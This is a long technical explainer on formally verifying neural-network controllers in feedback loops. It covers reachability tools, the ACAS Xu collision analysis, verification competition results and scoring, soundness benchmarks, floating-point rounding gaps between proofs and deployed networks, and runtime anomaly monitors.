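Suppose x starts between 0.4 and 0.5 and the safety limit is x = 0.8. With u = −2x, the next value of x is 0.9x, so x shrinks at every step and never reaches the limit.

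A crude tool bounds the controller and the plant separately, with u between −1 and −0.8 and 1.1x between 0.44 and 0.55. Combining the extremes gives a range of 0.34 to 0.47 for the next x. The true range is narrower, 0.36 to 0.45, because some of those combinations cannot occur, such as the largest x with the weakest command.

The next step starts from a range that is already too wide and widens it further. After ten steps, the computed range is −0.46 to 0.84, which crosses the limit. The true range is 0.14 to 0.17. The tool therefore fails to prove that the system is safe, even though it is.

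Splitting the starting range into ten pieces and following each one separately keeps the computed ranges below 0.8 until step 20. This is ten steps longer than without splitting, but it takes ten times the work. With six state variables instead of one, ten pieces per variable would make a million pieces.

It is usually better to keep track of how x and u depend on each other. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, present a tool called CLIPPER that first tries a faster method, which discards these dependencies after every step. Where the safety check fails, CLIPPER switches to a slower method that tracks them from the start.

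The choice of shape causes a separate error, known as the wrapping effect. If a square turns by 45°, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. A tool that draws a new upright box after each such turn doubles the area, so after ten turns its box is about 1,000 times too large.

Because of these errors, an enclosure that touches the unsafe set does not prove that the system is unsafe. Unless the tool finds an actual run that fails, it has to return "unknown". The controller may be unsafe, or the enclosure may be too large.

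### A safe network and a safe loop

Many verification tools analyze the network without the plant. One standard property for a collision-avoidance network is that it commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A tool can prove this by analyzing a single execution of the network.

Even if the property holds, the turn may not prevent a collision, because the aircraft may turn too slowly or the network may reverse its advice a second later. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that the analysis must include the system's dynamics to guarantee safety. VNN-COMP, a contest for neural-network verification, tests properties of networks alone, while a separate contest, ARCH-COMP, has a category for closed loops.

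A property of the network can still guarantee a safe loop if someone first derives it from the dynamics. Suppose a car approaches a slower one, where v is the difference in their speeds and b is the strongest braking available. The car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to avoid a collision, which is 10 metres if v is 10 m/s and b is 5 m/s². If a tool proves that the network always brakes hard enough to keep at least this distance, the car will never hit the one in front, however long the drive.

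*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes this approach. The approach can be faster than following sets of states through time, because the tool does not have to analyse the dynamics along with the network. The proof also covers unlimited time. But someone has to find the right condition and prove that it is enough to avoid failure, which is much harder for two manoeuvring aircraft than for two cars in a lane.

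### The ACAS Xu networks

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration of why the whole loop matters. ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Once a second, it advises a weak turn (1.5° per second) or a strong turn (3° per second) to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate an early prototype's table in about 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons.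 Many groups have tested their verification tools on these networks, but they have mostly checked properties of a single network.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Real conditions are much harder, so a proof under these assumptions would be only a first step, but a collision under them is a serious fault.

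#### Searching backwards from collisions

A failure meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran started from these failures and worked backwards:

1. They divided all the failure states into blocks, using steps of 500 feet, 100 ft/s and 1.5° of heading. With every previous advisory, and with both level and non-level encounters, this made 1,267,200 blocks.
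2. For each block, they calculated exactly which states one second earlier would lead into it under a given advisory.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the network on each grid point. They kept only the states in which the network really gives that advisory.
4. They repeated this one second at a time. If no states were left, nothing could lead to that block. If the path reached a separation of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system becomes active, they had a possible collision from a legitimate start.
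5. They replayed that start with the original networks and no rounding. If there was no collision, they made the grid finer and searched again.

The method only has to run the networks, so it works for networks of any size or type and avoids the floating-point problems that can affect tools for calculating bounds through a network's layers. Refining the grid will eventually either prove the rounded system safe or find a collision in the original one.

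The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

In another, more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the system's own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turned the aircraft back into that path. Developers often judge such systems by comparing near-collision counts in simulation with and without them. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened otherwise.

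In a third case, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder was directly behind the aircraft, and the number encoding its bearing jumped from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure.

#### What random simulation missed

To compare their search with simulation, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with the aircraft closing vertically. They drew speeds and angles evenly from the full operating range. The same-altitude batches averaged 17.07 failures each, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The batches with vertical closing averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million.

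At those rates, a campaign of 100,000 level encounters would finish without a failure about one time in three, and a campaign of 1.5 million non-level encounters would do so 93% of the time. The backward search started from the collisions, so it did not depend on finding one by chance.

The simulations also gave a misleading picture of which speeds were dangerous:

| Fastest own aircraft in a failure | Random simulation | Backward search |
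|---|---|---|
| Level encounters | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Non-level encounters | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe above 500 ft/s. The 343 ft/s figure is especially weak, because 0.07 failures per batch means only about seven failures in 150 million runs.

These rates do not measure how often the system would fail in service, because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. An earlier study, which Bak and Tran cite, simulated 1.5 million encounters that were more realistic and included sensor noise. It estimated the probability of a near-collision at about one in 10,000, but could not separate failures caused by the networks from those caused by noise. Bak and Tran's collisions occur with perfect sensors, so noise cannot explain them.

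#### The part they could prove

Most of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the system to high own speeds. They proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and they found a real collision at 964 ft/s.

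The proof does not cover the original networks, which could give different advice between grid points. A developer could fix this by rounding the inputs on the aircraft too, which would probably reduce performance slightly. The proof also checks for failures only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

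They also proved that the system, with rounded inputs, is safe at one fixed pair of speeds, 200 ft/s for the own aircraft and 185 ft/s for the intruder. The proof took 60.6 seconds on 128 processors, which is at most about two processor hours. An earlier analysis of a similar but simpler system at those speeds took 227 processor hours, roughly 100 times as much. Over its full range, the system has been shown to be unsafe.

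### Limits on what any tool can decide

Part of the difficulty is built into the problem. A system that combines continuous motion with sudden switches, such as an aircraft that changes its turn rate with each new advisory, is a hybrid system. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, cite a 1995 result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems. This means no program can always finish and correctly determine whether such a system can reach a given state, however fast the computer is.

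Verifying even a network on its own is an NP-complete problem, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves all cases of such a problem in polynomial time.

Proving that the closed loop avoids failure is hard because neurons can switch between two modes. A common type passes on a positive input and otherwise outputs zero. If 50 neurons can each be in either mode, there are about 10^15 combinations. A closed loop runs the network again at every step, so 50 steps with a 300-neuron network involve 15,000 neuron evaluations.

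Both results are about the worst case, and neither rules out a proof for a particular controller. Tools avoid undecidability by limiting the horizon and allowing the answer "unknown". They use bounds to rule out many combinations at once, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

### Closed-loop proofs in 2026

The ARCH competition gives the best public view of what these tools can do. In July 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reported on four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

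| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Horizon | Tools that proved it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 steps (5 s) | 4 | 0.1–3.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 steps (10 s) | 3 | 7–11 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 steps (6 s) | 2 | 135 and 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 steps (6 s) | 4 | 2–33 s |
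| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 steps (5 s) | 2 | 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 steps (40 s) | 0 | – |

None of the controllers in the competition has more than about 1,000 neurons. The answers were almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach was two to four times faster on several benchmarks.

The starting sets are also small. For the unicycle, a simplified car, the proof covers starting positions within a square 0.05 units wide and headings within 0.01 radians of each other. For the quadrotor, simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set 100 times narrower than the original in each of six variables, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

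The unsolved docking problem is an example of an "unknown" result. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed set of reachable states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved shape of the speed limit. A thin margin probably makes this worse. The fastest permitted start is only about 0.007 m/s below the limit, so even a slight overestimate of the reachable set crosses it. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting speeds in each direction.

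The navigation results suggest that developers can make a controller easier to verify through robust training, which adjusts the network using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robustly trained controller about 180 times faster than the one with standard training.

The result can also depend on how the model treats time. For a simple pendulum, three tools proved that the controller met its specification when each command was held for 0.05 seconds. immrax modelled the network as acting continuously and found a run that violates the specification. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett advanced the plant in fixed time steps rather than continuously, and the controller violated the specification in that model too. These results are consistent because the three models describe different closed loops.

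#### Working from both ends

Forward analysis loses precision with every step, so replacing the last few steps with a backward search can help. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute forwards from the initial states and backwards from the unsafe states. If the resulting sets do not overlap, and no earlier forward set contains an unsafe state, no run can fail. To prove that the system also reaches its goal, they check that the forward set lies inside a set of states from which the system is certain to reach it. That second set must be an under-approximation, because including one state from which the system could miss the goal would invalidate the proof.

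On a unicycle with a 1,000-neuron controller and a horizon of 50 steps, forward analysis alone took 49 minutes to prove both that the system avoids the unsafe states and that it reaches the goal. FABRIC proved the first in about 7 minutes, using only three backward steps, and the second in another 6 minutes, making it 3.7 times as fast overall.

FABRIC was not always faster than forward analysis. For a six-variable model of a rotating body with a horizon of ten steps, it took up to twice as long to prove both properties. On an easy four-variable benchmark, it was slower at proving each property separately. For the rotating body, increasing each of the network's three layers from 32 to 128 neurons raised the time for forward analysis by only 3%, from 116 to 120 minutes, which suggests that the plant's dynamics accounted for most of the computation.

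CLIPPER, which followed in September, is much faster on some problems. It verified a unicycle with a 500-neuron controller in 79 seconds, while an older method from the same group took 66 minutes. CORA needed only 13 seconds, probably because the wrapping effect makes CLIPPER's upright boxes less precise when the vehicle turns. In this discrete-time version of the competition, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem.

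Comparing verification times from different studies can be misleading. CLIPPER took 3.5 seconds to verify a rotating body over 30 steps and FABRIC took about an hour for ten steps, but FABRIC's starting set had a billion times the volume.

### Repairing a controller that fails verification

When verification fails, developers can retrain the controller, but this may introduce new faults elsewhere. Overriding the last command before the failure may be too late, because a car that is already too close and too fast will crash even if it brakes. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, uses the failed proof to find where the controller should have acted differently.

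It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. The type in the study learns by gradient descent, like a neural network, but ends up as a logic circuit. The verifier can therefore look up the command for a cell instead of calculating bounds on it. ReachECO then proceeds as follows:

1. It follows boxes of states forwards until one might become unsafe at the next step.
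2. It looks for another command that would keep that box safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for two safe commands in a row, then three, and so on.
3. It collects the requirements from all such failures and uses a solver to choose one command per cell that satisfies them, staying close to the original controller.
4. It patches those cells and resumes the proof from the earliest step that the change affects.

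If the method returns a controller, that controller comes with a proof that the closed loop avoids failure. If it returns "unknown", a safe repair may still exist, because the enclosures may have been too large or the method may not have tried the right commands.

Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers for a cruise-control problem with two state variables, in about 19 seconds each, and proved that they stay safe for all time from a set of starting states. That set covers about 96% of the states in the tested range from which braking can still prevent a collision. Retraining the controllers for safety with another method produced no controller that avoided every collision, even in simulation.

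For spacecraft docking, Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting region than the competition's and followed the spacecraft until it docked, which took more than 850 steps. They certified three controllers in 0.25 to 1.09 hours. One needed no changes. Another was safe in only 76% of simulated runs from the starting region until ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The method could not certify the competition's own network, so it did not solve the competition's problem, but it shows that the task becomes provable with a controller built for verification. All the systems in the study had few state variables, and the researchers name larger systems as the main remaining challenge.

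In Kresse and colleagues' last example, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a failure, which puts its failure probability below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. The simulated runs had almost never entered some of the repaired cells. Either the 1,000 runs had missed a rare collision, or the enclosures had included states that the car could never reach. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which, so the failed proof does not show that the original controller was unsafe.

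## What a mathematically sound result leaves open

A proof about a closed loop covers only the situations, equations and code included in the analysis. The machine can still fail in a situation that was left out, or because its physics or software differs from what was analysed. The program that produced the proof may also contain a bug.

### Reading a safety theorem

Reachability results usually have this form:

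for every starting state x(0) in X0, every disturbance d in D and every time t from 0 to T, the state x(t) is outside U

Here f is the model that determines how x changes, π is the controller that sets the commands, and U is the set of unsafe states.

Suppose engineers prove such a theorem for a car that follows another on a motorway. Both cars start at 25 m/s, between 40 and 60 metres apart. The front car may brake at up to 5 m/s², the following car can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the proof covers ten seconds. U contains every state in which the two cars touch. Each symbol leaves something out:

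- X0: A third car cuts in 15 metres ahead. The theorem does not cover a start this close.
- D: The front car hits a stationary lorry and stops far more sharply than its brakes would allow.
- T: After ten seconds the gap is 12 metres and shrinking by 2 m/s. If nothing changes, the cars touch six seconds after the proof ends.
- x: The state consists of the gap and the two speeds. It doesn't include sideways position, so the car can drift out of its lane without contradicting the theorem.
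- f: On a wet road the car can brake at only 4 m/s². Its stopping distance from 25 m/s rises from 39 to 78 metres.
- π: In the proof, the controller knows the exact gap. In the car, the radar loses the front car for half a second, during which the following car travels about 12 metres.
- U: The car brakes hard, and a van hits it from behind. U contains only contact with the car in front.

A result that holds at "every time" may cover only fixed time steps, because some tools check only those. Bak and Tran, for example, checked ACAS Xu once a second. The set of starting states can also be empty. If someone swaps two numbers and asks for a gap above 60 metres and below 40, no starting state qualifies, so the theorem is true of any controller, including one that never brakes.

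If the theorem is true, the cars can touch within the ten seconds only when at least one assumption fails, so the probability of such a collision is no higher than the probability that an assumption fails. This bound is useful because engineers may find it easier to measure how often other drivers cut in than how often their own car crashes. But if drivers cut in on one trip in 50, the theorem allows a crash on every one of those trips. To claim one failure in a billion hours from the proof alone, engineers would have to show that its assumptions fail no more often than that, which raises Butler and Finelli's problem with testing times again.

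### From a sound method to a safe machine

A sound method does not guarantee a correct tool, because the program may implement the method incorrectly. The hill checker for the 2000 kg car is sound because it rounds every slope up to the next even number of degrees. If a programming mistake made it round down instead, it would test a 5.5° hill as 4° and approve it, although the car's limit is about 5°.

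The faulty tool also approves a 3° hill after testing it as 2°. That answer happens to be true, but the tool has not proved it. A correct proof would involve testing the hill as 4°. Even a correct proof from a correct tool would not cover a headwind, which the model leaves out.

### Planting errors for the tools to miss

Checking a verification program is difficult because nobody knows the right answer to most hard problems. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the first tool may have solved a hard problem or it may have a bug. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in one set of image-recognition problems, and no other entrant found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

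Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recount this case and offer a way to catch such errors. They train networks that are known to violate the property in question:

1. They take an input with a known correct label and a small range of permitted changes to it. The property to verify is that the network gives the correct label throughout that range.
2. They choose a random point in the range and train the network to give a wrong label there. This point is the planted counterexample.
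3. At the same time, they train the network to resist the attacks that verifiers use to look for counterexamples. Otherwise a verifier could find the planted point straight away and would never attempt a proof.
4. They run a stronger attack and discard any counterexample that it finds.

The violation has to be small because the planted point is easier to find when the network is very confident in the wrong label. Half of the original examples have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

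The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks of several types. It exposed bugs in the leading verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Yang, Dai and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for their proofs of Lyapunov stability. Those proofs could still be correct, since the bugs may affect only other kinds of network or property. Still, the bugs show that a "verified" result needs a separate check, even when it comes from a respected tool.

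A tool that passes SoundnessBench may still be unsound, because the benchmark can only reveal errors that its own networks trigger. Those networks are classifiers, so the benchmark also does not test the calculations that some tools make for the plant.

### How the competitions score wrong answers

The annual VNN-COMP contest tests verification tools more broadly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing would therefore gain points on average if the tool were right more than 94% of the time. That threshold may be reasonable for a contest, but it would be a poor standard for approving an aircraft controller. The loss is also limited, because a tool with a negative total on one benchmark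 scores zero for it and keeps its points from the others.

When tools disagree, the organisers require the tool that reports a violation to supply an input that breaks the property when they run the network on it. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, a false proof counts as correct.

#### The SoundnessBench puzzle

The 2025 contest included 50 problems from a version of SoundnessBench. In the contest's files, a specification describes the failure, so "SAT" means a counterexample exists and "UNSAT" means the property holds. All the instances are SAT according to the benchmark's description, but one of the results tables lists them as UNSAT.

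The organisers scored the contest twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly, while the second allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The same answers received very different scores:

| Tool | Answered "holds" | Answered "violated" | Points, no tolerance | Points, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 12 | 30 | 420 | −1,500 |
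| CORA | 18 | 0 | 180 | −2,700 |

The UNSAT labels appear in the table for scoring without tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues explain that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. They do not apply this explanation to SoundnessBench specifically, but it fits the scores. α,β-CROWN probably found inputs that, when the organisers reran them, missed an exact violation by less than a millionth. With no exact counterexample on record, the scoring program would have labelled the problems UNSAT.

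The label therefore means that the organisers had no exact counterexample, and is not evidence that the properties hold. If the benchmark's description is right, all 30 "holds" answers from NeuralSAT and CORA were false proofs. The scoring without tolerance counted both these answers and α,β-CROWN's opposite answers to the same problems as correct.

The same thing happened on a set of 200 image-recognition problems. Without the tolerance, the tool NNV came first with 190 properties proven, while α,β-CROWN got credit for 29 counterexamples. Those add up to 219, so at least 19 problems had two contradictory answers that were both scored as correct. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's answers were scored as wrong, and it fell to last place. NNV's developers use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees for some larger networks, which may explain the errors.

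Across the main track, the tolerance raised the number of wrong answers or missing counterexamples from 62 to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, a sampling tool whose developer describes its "holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

#### The 2026 rules

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* acknowledges that contradictory answers could both have counted as correct in earlier years. The organisers now run every counterexample with a fixed version of the software, and its input must lie exactly within the permitted range. If the output breaks the property exactly, any tool that answered "holds" loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points and the others lose nothing. Contradictory answers can therefore still both score, but a valid proof can no longer be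 marked wrong because of a tolerance.

In the 2026 main track, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. These totals combine invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, with false proofs, which could put an unsafe controller into service.

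Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It declared 1,947 properties proven in the main track. If these were a random sample and the organisers could detect every false proof, the clean-run formula would give an upper bound of about 0.15% on its rate of false proofs. But the problems were not a random sample of those engineers face, and the organisers usually detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

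In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with results on the contest's Lyapunov problems for a drone, proving 68 properties and refuting 12. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both reported those totals, which makes a simple programming error less likely. But the tools share some techniques, so they could make the same mistake, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs.

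The contest has one benchmark with known answers of both kinds. Its author turned 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable and half not, into questions about neural networks. In 2026, CORA answered 99 correctly and got one wrong. The organisers say they will explore using known answers for scoring.

### Ideal numbers and computer numbers

Even a verifier without bugs may analyse a slightly different network from the one in the machine. Mathematicians define a network with real numbers, but computers round. In the common double-precision format, a computer can store every whole number up to 2^53, about nine quadrillion, but only every second one just above that. It cannot store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it down to 2^53. The order of a sum therefore changes the result:

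(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. That order can vary with the processor, the software and how the computer divides the work, and on some hardware it changes from one run to the next. The difference is usually tiny, and a throttle command that is off by a millionth won't matter. It can matter when a controller chooses between separate actions. The ACAS Xu networks score each advisory and select the one with the lowest score, so if "left" and "right" are almost tied, a rounding error could switch the advisory from one to the other.

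Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as the machine computes it. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. For example, suppose a verifier computes the sum above in the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 and keeps a lower and an upper bound at each step. Nothing needs rounding, so both bounds are 1, which is correct for the ideal sum. A machine that computes 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 instead gets 0, which is outside the bounds.

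If the verifier had followed the machine's order and rounded its bounds outwards, it would have obtained a range of 0 to 2, which contains both results. But this requires knowing which orders the machine might use. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and a layer of a network may add hundreds of them. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the result would still describe the ideal network.

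Szász and colleagues then tested well-known verifiers on networks designed to exploit this gap. Every verifier they tested could approve a network whose deployed version behaved differently from the ideal one. Jia and Rinard had earlier misled verifiers through rounding errors, but their approach, unlike the newer one, worked only when the verifier and the deployed network used different precision.

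The networks in this experiment were deliberately built to be malicious, so the result does not show how often an ordinary controller would violate its proof. The result is most worrying for a company that buys a trained network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. But ordinary networks can also fail this way. Szász and colleagues cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), who found that reordering operations alone can make a network get some inputs wrong.

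### Four ways to narrow the gap

Engineers can make the proof match the running code more closely in several ways, but none of them makes the theorem's X0, D, T, f or U more realistic.

#### Fixed-point controllers

A fixed-point controller stores each number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so the order of addition no longer affects the result. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification.

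The proof has to cover the fixed-point network, because converting the original network after verifying it changes π. Engineers also have to show that no sum can overflow, and the coarser numbers may make the controller less precise.

#### Verifiers that produce proofs

Some verifiers output a record of the steps that led to their answer. For the one-state plant with a = 1, the record might split the range from 0.5 to 0.9 into four intervals and give an upper bound on V' for each. Anyone could check that the intervals cover the whole range and that every bound is correct and negative. If a bug had made the verifier skip the interval from 0.7 to 0.8, this check would reveal the gap.

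This catches any bug in the verifier's search that leads to a false proof. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers, so they cannot test most others. The VNN-COMP organisers eventually want to require proofs for "holds" answers, but do not yet.

#### Independent proof checkers

A verifier's written proof is most useful if a separate program checks it. The checker doesn't have to search for a proof, so it can be much smaller than the verifier, and its developers can inspect it more thoroughly or even prove it correct. Engineers can then use a fast, complicated verifier while having to trust only the checker.

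The checker can still confirm the wrong theorem if it misreads the specification in the same way as the verifier. This is a practical concern because, until recently, each VNN-COMP team wrote its own program to read the specification files, and the programs differed in subtle ways. In 2026 the contest introduced a new version of the file format with a formal grammar and shared software for reading it. A checker that assumes ideal arithmetic also leaves the rounding problem unsolved.

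#### Margins larger than the rounding error

Engineers can also prove a stronger property than they need. If the deployed network's output never differs from the ideal output by more than e, a proof that the ideal output stays above e guarantees that the deployed output stays above zero.

For a sum of n numbers x_1 to x_n, with ordinary rounding to the nearest value, the error in any order is at most

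e = (n − 1) · u · Σ|x_i|

where u is about 6 × 10^−8 in single precision and 1.1 × 10^−16 in double. With 50 numbers no larger than 1 in size, e is about 0.00015 in single precision. A proof that the ideal sum is always above 0.001 would therefore hold for the machine, whatever order it used. For the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in double precision, e is about 4. The ideal answer of 1 is well inside that margin, so a careful verifier would return "unknown".

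To apply the error bound to a whole network, engineers have to carry it through every layer. The final bound may be so loose that harmless networks fail the check, especially those with very large intermediate values. Measuring the error on ordinary test runs would be easier but would not give a guarantee.

In a closed loop the rounding error recurs at every step, so engineers can include it in D as a small disturbance to the command. Near the target, a constant command error of 0.001 leaves the one-state plant off by 0.001. Engineers can allow for errors in the plant model in the same way, but those errors are usually much larger, and measuring them requires hardware.

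## How anomaly checks are built and scored

The assumptions behind a safety proof can fail years after a machine enters service, when a part wears out or the weather goes beyond anything simulated. Engineers therefore run anomaly checks alongside the controller to raise an alarm when measurements or behaviour are unexpected.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

A residual check uses a model of the plant to predict the next measurement. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one, and the check raises an alarm if the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

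In the one-state plant from earlier, the next x after 0.1 seconds is roughly 1.1x + 0.1u. If x is 0.40 and the command u is −0.80, the model predicts 0.36, so a measurement of 0.37 gives a residual of 0.01. If small random disturbances normally produce independent residuals that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, a threshold of 0.039 gives a false alarm in about one check in 10,000.

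At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 checks gives about 3.6 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one in 1,000 hours, the engineer needs a rate of one in 36 million checks. If the residuals followed a perfect bell curve, a threshold of 0.056 would be enough. But real disturbances often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and the engineer would need thousands of hours of normal operation to measure how often residuals that large occur.

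A large residual shows that the prediction and the measurement disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Software that is programmed to treat the disagreement as a sensor failure can discard good data, as reportedly happened when a lunar lander's software rejected a correct altitude reading.

### Adding up small errors

Suppose the actuator develops a fault and pushes 0.1 harder than commanded. Every residual shifts by 0.01, well below the threshold of 0.039. The controller also partly masks the fault by holding x within about 0.1 of the target. The residual check would take about 52 seconds on average to raise an alarm, and would do so only when a random disturbance added enough to the shift to cross the threshold.

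A cumulative-sum test finds such faults sooner by adding up the residuals r:

new S = the larger of 0 and (S + r − 0.005)

The check raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds 0.08. In normal operation, subtracting 0.005 at each check moves S back towards zero. With the fault, S grows by about 0.005 per check and reaches 0.08 after about 16 checks, or 1.6 seconds. A second sum does the same for negative residuals. Together, the two sums produce about one false alarm in 10,000 checks, the same rate as the simple threshold.

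Some monitors instead adjust their threshold to keep the alarm rate at a chosen level. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this works even when conditions change, but that a monitor that tolerates harmless drift also tolerates a fault that resembles it. The threshold rises with the fault while the alarm rate stays on target, so a steady alarm rate is not evidence that such a monitor is still catching faults.

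### Four measures of performance

Engineers judge a check by four quantities:

- False-alarm rate: how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, per check, per run or per hour.
- Missed-detection rate: the share of faulty runs in which it raises no alarm, or none in time.
- Detection delay: the time from the start of the fault to the alarm.
- Time left to act: the time from the alarm to the last moment at which a response can still prevent the failure.

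Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections and delay. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the right balance depends on the machine. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a small nuisance, while one that closes on a person is dangerous, so designers accept many false alarms. But for a system that automatically pulls fighter jets away from the ground, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off, leaving them without its protection.

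A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per check may still raise a false alarm in almost every run if each run includes many checks. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) avoids this by limiting the chance of any false alarm during a whole run.

### Measuring distance from familiar data

Nobody has a simple equation that predicts the next camera image, so designers of checks for camera-based controllers often measure how unfamiliar the current image is instead. They convert each image from successful runs into a list of numbers, usually taken from inside the controller's own network, and store these lists. During operation, the check calculates the distance from the current image's list to the nearest stored one and raises an alarm if that distance is too large.

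*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored lists with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its outputs on data from successful runs. The gap between their outputs is small on familiar inputs and grows on unfamiliar ones, so it serves as the distance.

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. Römer and colleagues tested monitors on five robot tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope, with changes to the objects or their positions. The robot could often cope with the change, but an established distance-based method still raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

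Their own monitor therefore also measures the controller's uncertainty by sampling many possible next movements and calculating how widely they scatter. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm, the monitor caught 98% of failures but raised an alarm in 82% of successful runs. When an alarm required both signals, it caught 72% of failures and raised an alarm in 16% of successful runs.

### Setting a threshold by conformal prediction

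Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold for any of these scores without assuming a bell curve. To limit false alarms to a share ε of normal runs, the engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Carry out N normal runs that played no part in building the score, and record the highest score in each.
2. Sort these N values from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number, and use the k-th smallest value as the threshold.

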